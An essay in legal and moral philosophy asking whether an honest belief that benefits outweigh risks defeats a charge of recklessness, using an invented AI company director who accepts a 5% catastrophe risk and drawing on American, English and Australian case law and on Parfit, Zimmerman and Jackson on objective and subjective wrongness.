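# Does a sincere belief that benefits outweigh risks defeat a charge of recklessness?

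## The charge of recklessness and the honest beliefs offered against it

Both criminal law and ordinary morality treat recklessness as a kind of fault. On the standard account, a person is reckless if they take a risk of harm that they are aware of and that is unjustified. For example, a builder is reckless if he knows that a scaffold may collapse but sends workers up it anyway to save a day. Some people accused of recklessness reply that they never noticed the danger, while others say they considered it and honestly judged that the action was worth the risk. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much such a judgement can excuse.

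In an invented case, the director of an AI company must decide whether to build a system more capable than any in existence. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, up to human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control. She also expects enormous benefits, especially in medicine. She has said nothing she does not believe. She concludes that the benefits outweigh the risk and orders the work to proceed. When critics call her reckless, she answers, "I honestly thought it was worth it."

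Her number is not unusual. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the estimated probability of catastrophe was above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. The experts' threshold for a catastrophe may differ from the director's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, giving a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster.

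People do make this accusation. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the industry's rush towards superintelligence. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) described a revived debate over whether the companies are doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the charge consists of

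Intention, recklessness and negligence differ in the actor's state of mind about the harm. In the paradigm case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, a person intends a result when bringing it about is one of their reasons for acting. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, also counts side-effects that a person is certain of causing as intentional. The director neither wants a catastrophe nor thinks one certain, so she does not bring one about intentionally. Negligence is taking an unjustified risk that one was not aware of but should have been, and the director conceded that she was aware of the risk when she named a figure. That leaves recklessness, which is taking a risk one is aware of without a justification, so only the justification is still in dispute.

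A person can knowingly take a grave risk without being reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the stock example from the drafting notes to the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on. In it, a surgeon performs an operation that is very likely to kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. Duff weighs the seriousness and probability of the threatened harm against the value of the action. Even a small chance of a minor injury can be reckless if nothing worthwhile comes of it.

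A low probability also helps the director less than it might seem to. If the catastrophe were the death of everyone, about eight billion people, a 5% chance of it would amount to 400 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8 billion). Multiplication also may not be the right way to weigh the risk. The criminal law scholar Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, argues that it also matters how a risk is spread and whether the people exposed to it consent, or would consent if fully informed. He gives the example, credited to Leo Katz, of a driver rushing to hospital. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers is harder to justify than creating a 20% risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, although the ratio of lives is the same. The surgeon's patient bears the risk of the operation but also stands to gain from it and can normally consent to it, whereas nobody has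 asked the public to accept the director's 5% risk.

On the standard account, Duff explains, recklessness depends on what risk the actor believed she was taking and on whether taking it was reasonable by a standard independent of her opinion. The first test is subjective and the second is objective. She can regret the risk and hope that nothing happens, and still be reckless. If the benefits really do justify the risk, she is not reckless, because her judgment is correct. The question of whether sincerity is a defence therefore arises only when she is wrong about the benefits and risks.

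### Wrong, blameworthy, guilty

On the most familiar account, a person accused of wrongdoing who offers a justification denies having done wrong, while one who offers an excuse admits the wrong but denies being responsible or to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a refinement that suits the director's case better. Justified people have reasons for their action that the opposing reasons don't defeat, while excused people lack such reasons but have still lived up to what others could reasonably expect of them. Its example of an excuse is duress, as when a gunman threatens to shoot someone unless they shoot another person. The other person's right to life outweighs the reason to obey, but people can understand why someone under that threat would give in.

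The director could plead an excuse, such as "My investors would have ruined me if I had stopped", or a justification, such as "Stopping would have made a catastrophe more likely". The excuse is weak. If the justification succeeds, there is no recklessness to excuse, because the lack of a justification is part of what recklessness means.

Excuses make sense only because a person can act wrongly without being blameworthy. *When Ignorance is No Excuse* (Alvarez and Littlejohn, 2017) describes someone who spoons arsenic into a guest's tea, not knowing that it is mixed in with the sugar. The host should not have given the guest arsenic, but deserves no blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lays out the two conditions philosophers usually set for blame: the person had enough control over the action, and their knowledge or beliefs make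 it fair to hold them to account. Nobody forced the director to act, so her defence has to rest on what she believed.

The moral charge also differs from a legal one, because a prosecutor needs an offence that covers the conduct and must prove each element of it beyond reasonable doubt. Some offences cover creating a risk of disaster, even if no disaster follows. Under the model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), the state must prove that the defendant recklessly created a risk of widespread injury or damage, but need not prove that anyone was hurt. Pennsylvania has a felony of risking catastrophe (FindLaw, *Causing or risking catastrophe*), which its courts applied to people who had poured hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a public water supply. According to ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the court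 held that the risk was enough, even though the government had contained much of the pollution.

These statutes are aimed at fires, explosives and poisons, and it is unclear whether any of them would cover the training of an AI system. For the gravest case there is only a proposal, in *Endangering Humanity*, for a new international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about near human extinction. If the director could not be prosecuted because of a gap in the law, that would still not answer a critic who says that she gambled with other people's lives.

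### Five beliefs in one sentence

"I honestly thought it was worth it" can express at least five different beliefs, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing.

| Belief | In the director's words | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| There is no risk | "This system could not cause a catastrophe." | A way in which it could |
| The risk is small | "The chance is only one in twenty." | Better evidence for a higher figure |
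| Precautions have removed the risk | "We test for that, and we can always switch it off." | A danger that the tests miss, or a switch that fails |
| A justifying fact holds | "If we stop, a less careful rival will build it first." | A rival that would also stop, or that is just as careful |
| The good outweighs the bad (the weighing judgement) | "A cure for cancer is worth a 5% chance of disaster." | An argument about what the cure and the disaster are worth |

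Each belief answers a different part of the charge. Someone who really believes there is no risk lacks the awareness that recklessness requires, and is negligent at worst. The director cannot say this while standing by her 5% estimate. Someone who believes the risk is small is still aware of it, but a court or critic who judges the director by the risk she believed she was taking will weigh a risk of one in twenty, even if the true figure was one in three.

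The belief about precautions works like one or the other of these, depending on whether she thinks her safeguards have removed all of the danger or most of it. It can also lead to double counting. If her 5% estimate already accounts for the safeguards, she cannot cite them again to lower it.

A justifying fact is one that would make the risk worth taking if it were true. Whether competition justifies the director's 5% risk of catastrophe depends on what the rival will actually do. Suppose the rival's system would carry a 10% risk, and the rival will hold back if she builds hers first. Then going ahead halves the danger to the world and is the better of two bad options. But if the rival will build its system whatever she does, her 5% comes on top of the rival's 10%, and competition does not justify it.

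These four beliefs are about facts: what the system can do, how likely a failure is, whether a safeguard works and what a competitor will do. Evidence could in principle show any of them to be mistaken. The weighing judgement is about value. Two people could agree on every probability and every consequence and still disagree about whether the cure is worth the risk. In ordinary speech, "the risk is small" often means "small enough to accept", which is a weighing judgement that sounds like a factual claim. When the director says that the benefits outweigh the risks, she is also making factual predictions, for instance that the system will help to cure cancer. Her weighing judgement is only that benefits of that size, at those odds, make the danger acceptable.

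Criminal law treats the two sorts of belief very differently. Simons illustrates this with a couple, Sam and Ruth, who leave their small child in the bath with the water running while they entertain guests downstairs. In one version they remember the child, but honestly believe that the chance of drowning is 1 in 1,000 and that an uninterrupted party is worth that risk. Their belief about the odds helps determine which risk they knowingly took, but their belief that the party was worth it is legally irrelevant. Simons observes that if it were a defence, terrorists with sufficiently unusual values would have a complete defence. The director's last line has the same form as Sam and Ruth's belief that the party was worth the risk, though the benefits and the harm are both far greater.

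### Sincere and reasonable

A belief is sincere if the person really holds it, and reasonable if it is well grounded. In another of Simons's versions, Sam and Ruth assure each other that the child is safe because they would hear a splash or a scream. Their belief is sincere but grossly unreasonable, and Simons supposes that the mistake comes from a selfish concern with their social standing.

The *Model Penal Code* defines a reasonable belief as one that "the actor is not reckless or negligent in holding". Under this definition, a false belief can be reasonable, and a lucky guess can be unreasonable even though it is true. The director might have reached her 5% by commissioning outside forecasts and taking the pessimistic ones seriously, or she might have picked it because it sounded responsible without being alarming. She is sincere in both cases. Accusing her of lying therefore requires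 different evidence from accusing her of carelessness, and rebutting one accusation does not rebut the other.

Sincerity is also hard to check from outside, since the director is the main witness to her own mind. Even if her belief is sincere, it may also have to be reasonable to defeat the charge. The drafters' example doesn't settle this, because the surgeon in it *reasonably* thinks that the patient has no safer chance. It doesn't cover a surgeon who believes this honestly but unreasonably.

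### The main positions

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan take the most generous view of factual mistakes in *Crime and Culpability*, the book Simons reviews. They would make recklessness the only criminal fault and judge people by the risks they believed they were creating, however unreasonable the belief. But the court would decide whether the actor's reasons justified those risks. Simons doubts that such leniency about facts can be combined with such strictness about values, since a mistake about the facts may itself come from not caring enough about other people. Duff sees recklessness as practical indifference, a lack of concern for others that shows in the action itself.

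Moral philosophers disagree about whether a mistaken judgement that benefits outweigh risks excuses the person who acts on it. Michael Zimmerman holds that a person who does wrong without knowing it is wrong is culpable only if they are culpable for their ignorance. On this view, a director who blamelessly reached a mistaken view of what is worth risking would be blameless in acting on it. Alvarez and Littlejohn reply that blameless ignorance of facts excuses in a way that moral ignorance does not, so an employer who can see exactly what her demands are doing to her workers is not excused by failing to see that it is wrong.

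*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) distinguishes two views of when a person is to blame for ignorance itself. Volitionists blame the person only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists blame the person whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose a director never suspected that her estimate needed checking because she gave little thought to the people at risk. Attributionists would blame her for her ignorance, but volitionists would not.

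## Who decides whether a known risk was justified

The director admits that she knew of the risk and says that it was worth taking. In a criminal trial, the jury, or the judge where there is no jury, takes the facts largely as the accused saw them and then decides for itself whether the risk was justified. Legislators and judges in the United States, England and Australia have worded this rule differently, but it works in much the same way in all three countries.

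### The American definition, phrase by phrase

The Model Penal Code recognises four kinds of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. If the definition of a crime does not mention fault, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. Under section 2.02(2)(c), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the actor's situation, given the nature and purpose of the conduct and "the circumstances known to him". Colorado modelled its definition on the Code's, and the Colorado Supreme Court explained most of these phrases in *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a fatal skiing collision.

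A person consciously disregards a risk by knowing about it and going ahead anyway. The awareness can be fairly general. The Colorado Supreme Court relied on an earlier case in which a drunk driver hit a car carrying children. He had not known they were there, but the jury could find that he knew any car might be carrying children, and that knowledge was enough. By the same reasoning, the director need not have foreseen exactly how her system would cause a catastrophe.

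David Treiman argues that a genuine effort to reduce a risk can sometimes show that a person did not "disregard" it, as Simons reports in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003). New York's highest court reasoned the same way in 1999 about an employer who had consulted city officials and warned workers to avoid a dangerous water pipe. Simons finds it unclear whether Treiman would extend this to someone who knows that a substantial risk remains. The director is in that position if her 5% estimate already accounts for all the safeguards.

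In Colorado, whether a risk is "substantial" depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The judges gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. Simons describes another reading, on which a risk must reach a fixed probability, say 5%, however bad the harm. A footnote in the Code's official commentary gives Colorado's reading some support, since it says a smaller risk might be enough if there is "no pretense of any justification" for running it. The director's 5% would probably count as substantial on either reading, and a far smaller chance of killing everyone might count on Colorado's.

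To decide whether the risk was "unjustifiable", the jury weighs it against the nature and purpose of the conduct. In the Colorado Supreme Court's version of the surgeon example, an operation has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The surgeon is not reckless, although the risk is very large. The reference to "circumstances known" to the actor limits what the jury can hold against her. Suppose a new drug would have cured the patient without surgery, but the surgeon had never heard of it. The jury would ignore the drug when deciding whether she was reckless, though it might still find her negligent for not having heard of it.

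A "gross deviation" is a worse lapse than the ordinary negligence for which a civil court awards damages. The jury compares the accused with a law-abiding person "in the actor's situation", a phrase the drafters did not intend to cover the defendant's own outlook. In commentary on duress that Simons quotes, they include size, strength, age and health in a person's "situation" but exclude temperament, and they want the word to have the same scope for recklessness. In a passage on provoked killings they also exclude "idiosyncratic personal values". The director's age and training could therefore be part of her situation, but an unusual willingness to risk other people's lives could not.

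The commentary also says that a jury should consider the risk, how substantial it was and the justifications for taking it, and ask what the accused was aware of on each point. The jury must then judge whether going ahead in light of all that was a gross deviation. Critics have called the definition too abstract for jurors to follow, but *Recklessness and Model Penal Code* disputes this.

The Code divides facts from values in the same way in section 3.02, its defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. The accused must believe her action was necessary to avoid a harm. That harm must also be greater than the one the law was meant to prevent, and her opinion about which is greater does not count.

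### England, Australia and New Zealand

English judges adopted a similar rule in R v G (2003). According to the summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The court accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread. The jury still convicted them because, under the Caldwell test then in force, it was enough that the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult.

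The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the boys' appeal. The judges thought someone who genuinely fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for it. They held that a person is reckless about a result if he knows it might happen and, given the facts he knows, running that risk is unreasonable. Duff had already used the same test, from a 1989 draft criminal code, to explain how the standard account combines a subjective question with an objective one.

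R v G adopted a subjective test only for whether the defendant saw the risk, which is the first half of the definition. The boys went free because they had not seen the danger. But the judges called it clearly blameworthy for people who see an obvious and significant risk of injuring others to take it anyway. They also did not expect guilty people to escape conviction by denying what they knew. In a passage that the High Court of Australia later quoted, Lord Bingham observed that defendants rarely admit to intending harm, but that juries readily infer it from the evidence. The director has named a figure for the risk, so a jury would not need to infer that the director knew about it.

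Section 5.4 of the Australian Criminal Code, which applies to federal offences, has the same two parts. As the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* sets out, the accused must be aware of a substantial risk, and taking it must be unjustifiable given the circumstances known to them. Under the section, whether the risk was unjustifiable is a question of fact, so the jury decides it. A Northern Territory provision makes the comparison more concrete by excusing a person who foresaw a harm without intending it if an ordinary person in similar circumstances, with the same foresight, would have gone ahead.

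New Zealand judges give jurors a series of questions to answer. The Courts of New Zealand's *Injuring with reckless disregard for the safety of others* gives the example of a Mr Smith who has injured a Ms Jones with a screwdriver. The jurors ask whether he recognised that swinging it near her risked injuring her, and whether he swung it anyway. They then ask whether taking that risk was unreasonable by the standard of a reasonable and prudent person, regardless of whether Smith thought it was reasonable.

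These laws differ more over how large the foreseen risk must be. In the state of Victoria, a person is reckless about injuring someone only if they foresaw that harm was probable, meaning likely and not just possible. The director's 5% risk could well be too small there, in which case the jury would never consider whether the benefits justified it.

Courts have had few chances to weigh benefit against risk for a defendant with a serious argument that the risk was justified. According to the official guide to the Australian code, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes, such arguments are rare because prosecutors seldom charge people whose risks might have been justified. When a defendant does raise one, it usually turns into a defence of duress or sudden emergency. The rule is clearly stated, but most of the people convicted under it had little benefit to weigh against the risk.

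### The skier at Vail

Nathan Hall's only justification for the risk he took was his own enjoyment. On the last day of the 1997 season, Hall, an 18-year-old lift operator and former ski racer, finished his shift at Vail in Colorado and skied down the mountain. Witnesses saw him going very fast straight down a bumpy slope, leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit another skier, Allen Cobb, fracturing the thickest part of Cobb's skull, and Cobb died.

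Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. A county court dismissed the charge because it did not think skiing "too fast for the conditions" was dangerous enough. A district court agreed, reasoning that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that threshold and sent the case to trial.

The judges also objected to describing Hall's conduct in such general terms. They pointed out that driving a truck is not especially dangerous but driving one with failing brakes on a highway is, so a court has to look at the particular conduct that created the risk. A detective had testified to only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain in eleven years, which showed that skiing is normally safe, but a jury could still find that Hall had skied in the particular way that risks a fatal collision. Likewise, "developing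 new technology" is an ordinary thing for a company to do, but a jury would consider the director's particular conduct, which was building this system with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The judges found that Hall's speed had served no direct interest except his own enjoyment, and that a reasonable person could conclude that this did not justify the danger. How much Hall himself valued the run did not affect their conclusion. They compared him with a reasonable, law-abiding person who was also a trained ski racer and resort employee. His training both raised the standard he had to meet and made it easier to infer that he knew the danger. An AI developer who understands the technology better than any other witness could expect a court to treat that expertise the same way.

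The court decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial. The jury, which according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Ski industry takes note of conviction* consisted entirely of skiers and snowboarders, convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide rather than the more serious crime of reckless manslaughter, which carried up to 16 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reported that he received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, and that an appeals court upheld the conviction. In Colorado the two crimes require the same gross deviation from reasonable care and differ in whether the accused was aware of the risk. The jurors therefore found the risk unjustifiable but probably doubted that Hall had realised he might kill someone.

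### Why an honest opinion is not enough

An English civil court rejected a similar plea in Vaughan v Menlove (1837). A farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, and people warned him over several weeks that it might catch fire by itself. He said that he would chance it, and made a kind of chimney through the stack as a precaution. The hay ignited and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since it was not his fault if he lacked the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that liability would then vary as much as the length of people's feet, and held that the farmer had to show the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

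The case became the classic authority for the objective test in negligence, under which a defendant can be liable without having noticed the danger. But this farmer had heard about the danger and decided to run the risk, so his plea is close to the director's. The main difference is that he stood to lose money, while she could go to prison. Modern criminal law takes account of this by requiring awareness of the risk and, in America, a gross deviation from the expected standard of conduct, but it does not let the accused set that standard.

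Tindal's remark about feet is an argument for holding everyone to the same standard. Duff makes the same argument about the criminal law, which he thinks should enforce basic standards of conduct that everyone ought to obey. He imagines a man who attacks someone for taking the parking space he wanted, and who considers the attack justified. If the man's own values decided whether it was justified, other people's protection from him would depend on how much he cared about parking. Duff concludes that it would be "absurd" to acquit a person of recklessness because she thought the risk reasonable, since in his view thinking an unreasonable risk reasonable is exactly the kind of fault that the law condemns.

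Duff makes this remark while setting out the views of his opponents, who hold that people should answer only for harms they intended or foresaw. He says that even they apply an objective standard to questions of value. The rule therefore does not depend on his own theory of recklessness. The remark rests on the assumption that a mistake about values is a fault in the person who makes it, and some philosophers deny that such mistakes are always blameworthy. A legislator could accept these philosophers' view of blame and still want one standard for everybody.

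The second reason is the maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. It applies most strongly when the person who judges a risk would benefit from taking it and other people would bear it. The director's company would take a large share of the profits if all went well. She would say that applying the maxim to her is unfair, because she and her family would die in the catastrophe too. Sharing the danger gives her a reason to be careful, but not the authority to decide what everyone else should risk.

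A third reason comes from the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Under section 2.02(9) of the Model Penal Code, the prosecution does not normally have to prove that the accused knew her conduct was a crime, or even that she was careless about whether it was. If the law forbids unjustifiable risks, a person who sincerely believes that hers is justifiable has arguably made a mistake about what the law forbids. The Code makes narrow exceptions, such as for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong, but the director's private assessment would not qualify. This reason is weaker than the other two because no statute specifies how much risk of catastrophe a cure for cancer would justify, so a person cannot look it up as she could the legal length of a shotgun barrel.

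### Knowing the facts and knowing that the risk is unjustifiable

The American definition of recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial *and unjustifiable* risk. The director could argue that she had to be aware that her risk was both, and she never thought it was unjustifiable. Simons finds the text ambiguous, but he thinks it fairly clear from the commentary that the accused has to be aware only that the risk is substantial. He would like the Code redrafted to make this explicit. Some states have already solved the problem by moving the word "unjustifiable" so that it describes the disregard instead of the risk.

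Simons distinguishes two meanings of "being aware of unjustifiability". A person might know the facts that make the risk unjustifiable, or she might also recognise that it is unjustifiable. Suppose the director knows that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, that the public has not agreed to it, and that a slower programme would deliver the same cures ten years later at a tenth of the risk. If those facts make her decision unjustifiable, she has the first kind of awareness, even if she is sure she chose well. If she had never heard of the slower programme, a jury would have to judge her decision without considering that alternative.

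In the commentary, the drafters want the jury to consider how far the accused was aware of the risk and of "factors relating to its unjustifiability". Simons calls this passage quite ambiguous and wonders whether it requires the accused to have some awareness that the risk was unjustifiable. But "factors" more naturally refers to facts than to conclusions. On that reading, the jury would consider the director's knowledge of the slower programme but not her opinion of it.

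In a passage that Simons cites, the criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler argues that the prosecution should also have to prove that the accused was aware of the risk's "very likely unjustifiability". On this view, the director's sincere belief that the benefits outweighed the risk would be a defence unless she suspected that she was probably wrong. A serious argument for this view starts from Simons's own remark that the Code's preference for recklessness expresses a classic liberal idea, that criminal liability should rest on a conscious choice to do wrong. Someone who honestly believes that a risk is worth taking has chosen to take it, but has not consciously chosen to do wrong.

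Simons finds Dressler's requirement implausible and cites Larry Alexander's argument against it. He illustrates awareness of a substantial risk with a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger, "I think I can probably avoid him, but anyway, it's worth the risk." The driver has also judged that the risk is worth taking, and under Dressler's rule that judgement could acquit him.

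Defenders of the rule would also have to explain why recklessness should require more insight than graver crimes do. A man who deliberately kills someone he sincerely believes deserves it is still a murderer. And the rule would reward people for not thinking, because a person who never asks what other people's lives are worth will never conclude that a risk to them is unjustifiable. Simons notices a related problem with a law against owning shotguns shorter than 18 inches. Someone who has never heard of the law is unlikely to think about the length of the gun, so a strict requirement of awareness would make diligent owners easier to convict than indifferent ones.

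English law once applied a requirement like Dressler's to crimes of dishonesty but later abandoned it. Under R v Ghosh (1982), a jury could convict a defendant of such a crime only if ordinary people would regard his conduct as dishonest and he realised that they would. The Supreme Court rejected the second condition in Ivey v Genting Casinos (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, had won about £7.7 million at a card game. He had noticed tiny differences in the patterns on the backs of the cards, and he pretended to be superstitious to get the dealer to turn the valuable cards round so that he could recognise them later. The casino refused to pay and Ivey sued. He lost, even though the trial judge accepted that he sincerely did not regard his method as cheating.

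In Ivey, the Supreme Court said that a jury should first establish what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, whether or not the belief was reasonable. It should then decide whether his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, even if he did not recognise that it was. The court criticised Ghosh partly because it made a jury less likely to convict a defendant the more warped his standards were. Ivey was a civil case, so these remarks did not strictly bind the criminal courts, but the Court of Appeal adopted them in 2020.

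The abandoned Ghosh test would have done little to help the director. Under it, people could not rely on their own standards if they knew that others would condemn them. If the test applied to recklessness, the result would depend on whether she realised that ordinary people would reject the risk she took, and she may well have realised it. The comparison with dishonesty is limited, however, because most people can recognise a card cheat when they know the facts, but have much less practice in weighing a small chance of extinction against large medical benefits. They may not have a settled standard to apply.

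### Where law-abiding people could disagree

The words "gross deviation" allow for some reasonable disagreement about whether a risk was justified. For example, a patient may be in constant pain but able to live for many years, and an operation would probably end the pain but has a 10% chance of killing her. She is unconscious, and nobody knows what she would want. One surgeon would operate and another would wait. A jury might think that operating was a mistake and still acquit the surgeon who did it, because a law-abiding person could have made the same choice. He is protected because his judgement was defensible. If he had taken the same risk to improve a scar, his sincere belief that it was justified would not have saved him.

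Unlike the American definition, the English and Australian definitions do not include the word "gross". On their wording, taking a risk that was only slightly unreasonable would be enough for recklessness, although the jury must still be sure that it was unreasonable. The American definition may therefore give a little more protection to an accused person with an arguable case.

This part of the test also has drawbacks. Simons observes that openly evaluative terms rely on the community's judgement of how serious the wrong was, which he counts in their favour. But such terms also make jurors more likely to bring in their own values, and may not give people fair warning of the standard a court will apply. Both worries are greater in a case like the director's, where jurors would have no similar verdicts to go by. One jury might think that no law-abiding person would accept a 5% chance of killing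 everyone in order to have cures sooner, while a jury that included the parent of a child with an incurable disease might disagree.

A defendant whose justification fails can still argue that she is less to blame than others convicted of the same offence. George Fletcher, whom Simons cites, argues that a car manufacturer that never investigates safety is more culpable than one that investigates and then weighs cost against safety badly. Simons suggests that some reckless people may be no worse than negligent ones if they acted to relieve suffering or to reduce the risk of harm. The director could use both points to ask for a lighter sentence.

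If a jury acquitted her, it would be hard to know why. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard* criticises the standard American formula for failing to separate the question of whether the law should prohibit the risk from the question of whether the person who disregarded it behaved badly enough to deserve a conviction. The jurors might have thought that her 5% was acceptable. Or they might have thought that nobody should take such a risk again, but that her error was not gross enough to make her a criminal.

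## Judging a risk by the actor's beliefs, the evidence or the outcome

Suppose the director is mistaken in putting the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and the test results and outside forecasts on her desk support a figure of 20%. She goes ahead, and no catastrophe follows. A critic could judge her decision by the 5% she believed in, by the 20% she had reason to believe in, or by the fact that everyone survived. The verdict may depend on which standard the critic uses.

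### Three senses of "wrong"

In *On What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" because he thought people who mix them up disagree needlessly. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing that the person's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing that the person believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and that these beliefs were true.

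In the magazine's example, a man takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. This was wrong in the belief-relative sense but not in the fact-relative sense, since he saved the child's life. In another version, he kindly lets the baby keep the candy, although he has noticed a warning label and failed to draw the obvious conclusion. He would have done nothing wrong if his beliefs were true, but given the evidence he had, he should have taken the candy away.

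Parfit's belief-relative sense of "wrong" covers only beliefs about facts. He has a separate, fourth sense for moral beliefs, in which an act is wrong if the person believes it is wrong. The director's decision is not wrong in that sense, because she approves of it. It is still wrong in the belief-relative sense if a 5% chance of catastrophe is too much to risk for the benefits she expects, even if all her factual beliefs are true. The criminal courts make the same distinction between a person's factual beliefs and her judgement that the benefits outweigh the risk.

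The moral philosopher W. D. Ross came to hold that people ought to do whatever they believe best suits their situation. On that view, the director's sincerity would be decisive. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, objects that any act, however vile, would then be right as long as the person believed it best suited the situation. Careful moral inquiry would also be pointless, since a person could find out what she ought to do by checking what she already believed.

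Zimmerman also doubts that distinguishing several senses of "ought" would help anybody who has to act. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he imagines a doctor, Jill, who must choose one of three drugs for a patient. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her favours C. An adviser who tells her that she ought objectively to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C has not told her which drug to give.

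### The best drug and the right drug

A case from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) has persuaded many philosophers that a risk should not be judged by the facts alone. A doctor is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows that drug B will partially cure him. She also knows that one of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which.

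Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, assigns +50 to a complete cure, +40 to a partial cure, 0 to no treatment and −100 to death. If the doctor picks A or C at random, the expected value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. That is worse than doing nothing, and much worse than the certain 40 from drug B. She would have to be more than 93% sure which drug was the cure to justify choosing it over B. If death counted as −10,000, which is closer to how most people would compare it with a skin complaint, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

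Suppose drug A is in fact the cure. Then A is the best choice in the fact-relative sense, and a doctor who knew everything would give it. But it would be wrong for this doctor to choose A, because she would be risking her patient's life to get a complete cure instead of a partial one. She should give B, even though she knows for certain that it is not the best drug.

Objectivists hold that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts, not on what the person believed or had evidence for. They usually answer apparent counterexamples, such as the host who unknowingly served arsenic, by separating wrongness from blame. G. E. Moore would say that a driver who joins a main road without slowing down, when the road happens to be empty, may be to blame but has not necessarily done wrong. Graham takes the separation further in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his example, Chen flips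 a light switch to help someone look for a wallet and unknowingly sets off a bomb that kills twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that Chen would have deserved blame even for refusing to help, although refusing would have saved those twenty lives.

Jackson's doctor is harder for objectivists to explain, because she is not mistaken about anything. If the right act is the one that is best in fact, then by giving drug B she deliberately does what she believes is wrong, which a conscientious person is not supposed to do. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), Graham answers that a conscientious person would accept a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a much graver one. In Littlejohn's numbers, drug B falls 10 short of the best outcome and the fatal drug falls 150 short, so guessing carries an expected shortfall of 75. Graham sees nothing odd in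 using an objective theory to value the outcomes and a decision theory to choose among them.

Zimmerman once leaned towards objectivism, but Littlejohn reports that examples of this kind, from the philosopher Donald Regan, changed his mind. He now holds that people ought to choose the act with the best prospects, given the evidence available to them. That is not always the act most likely to turn out best, since drug B is the one to give even though it has no chance of being the best. The right choice also doesn't depend on what the person believes, so a doctor who feels sure, without evidence, that A is the cure still ought to give B. Zimmerman adds that people can have a duty to improve their evidence, so a doctor who could identify the drugs with a phone call may be obliged to make it.

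Littlejohn doubts that this removes the difficulty, because people can fail to see what their evidence supports. In his example, your old statistics professor offers you two drugs for a patient, one that cures and one that kills. If you solve a probability problem, he will tell you truthfully which is the cure. If you get it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to lie. You answer 75% and he names drug A. Your answer is correct, so your evidence shows that A is the cure. But Littlejohn, who had not checked the calculation, would still give the patient a third drug, which is safe and would make her feel much better but not cure her. On his figures, that is the better choice for anyone less than about 71% confident in their answer. Evidence about the dangers of a new AI system is much harder to assess than a textbook problem is to solve. The director might have all the evidence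 that supports a figure of 20% and be unable to work out that it does.

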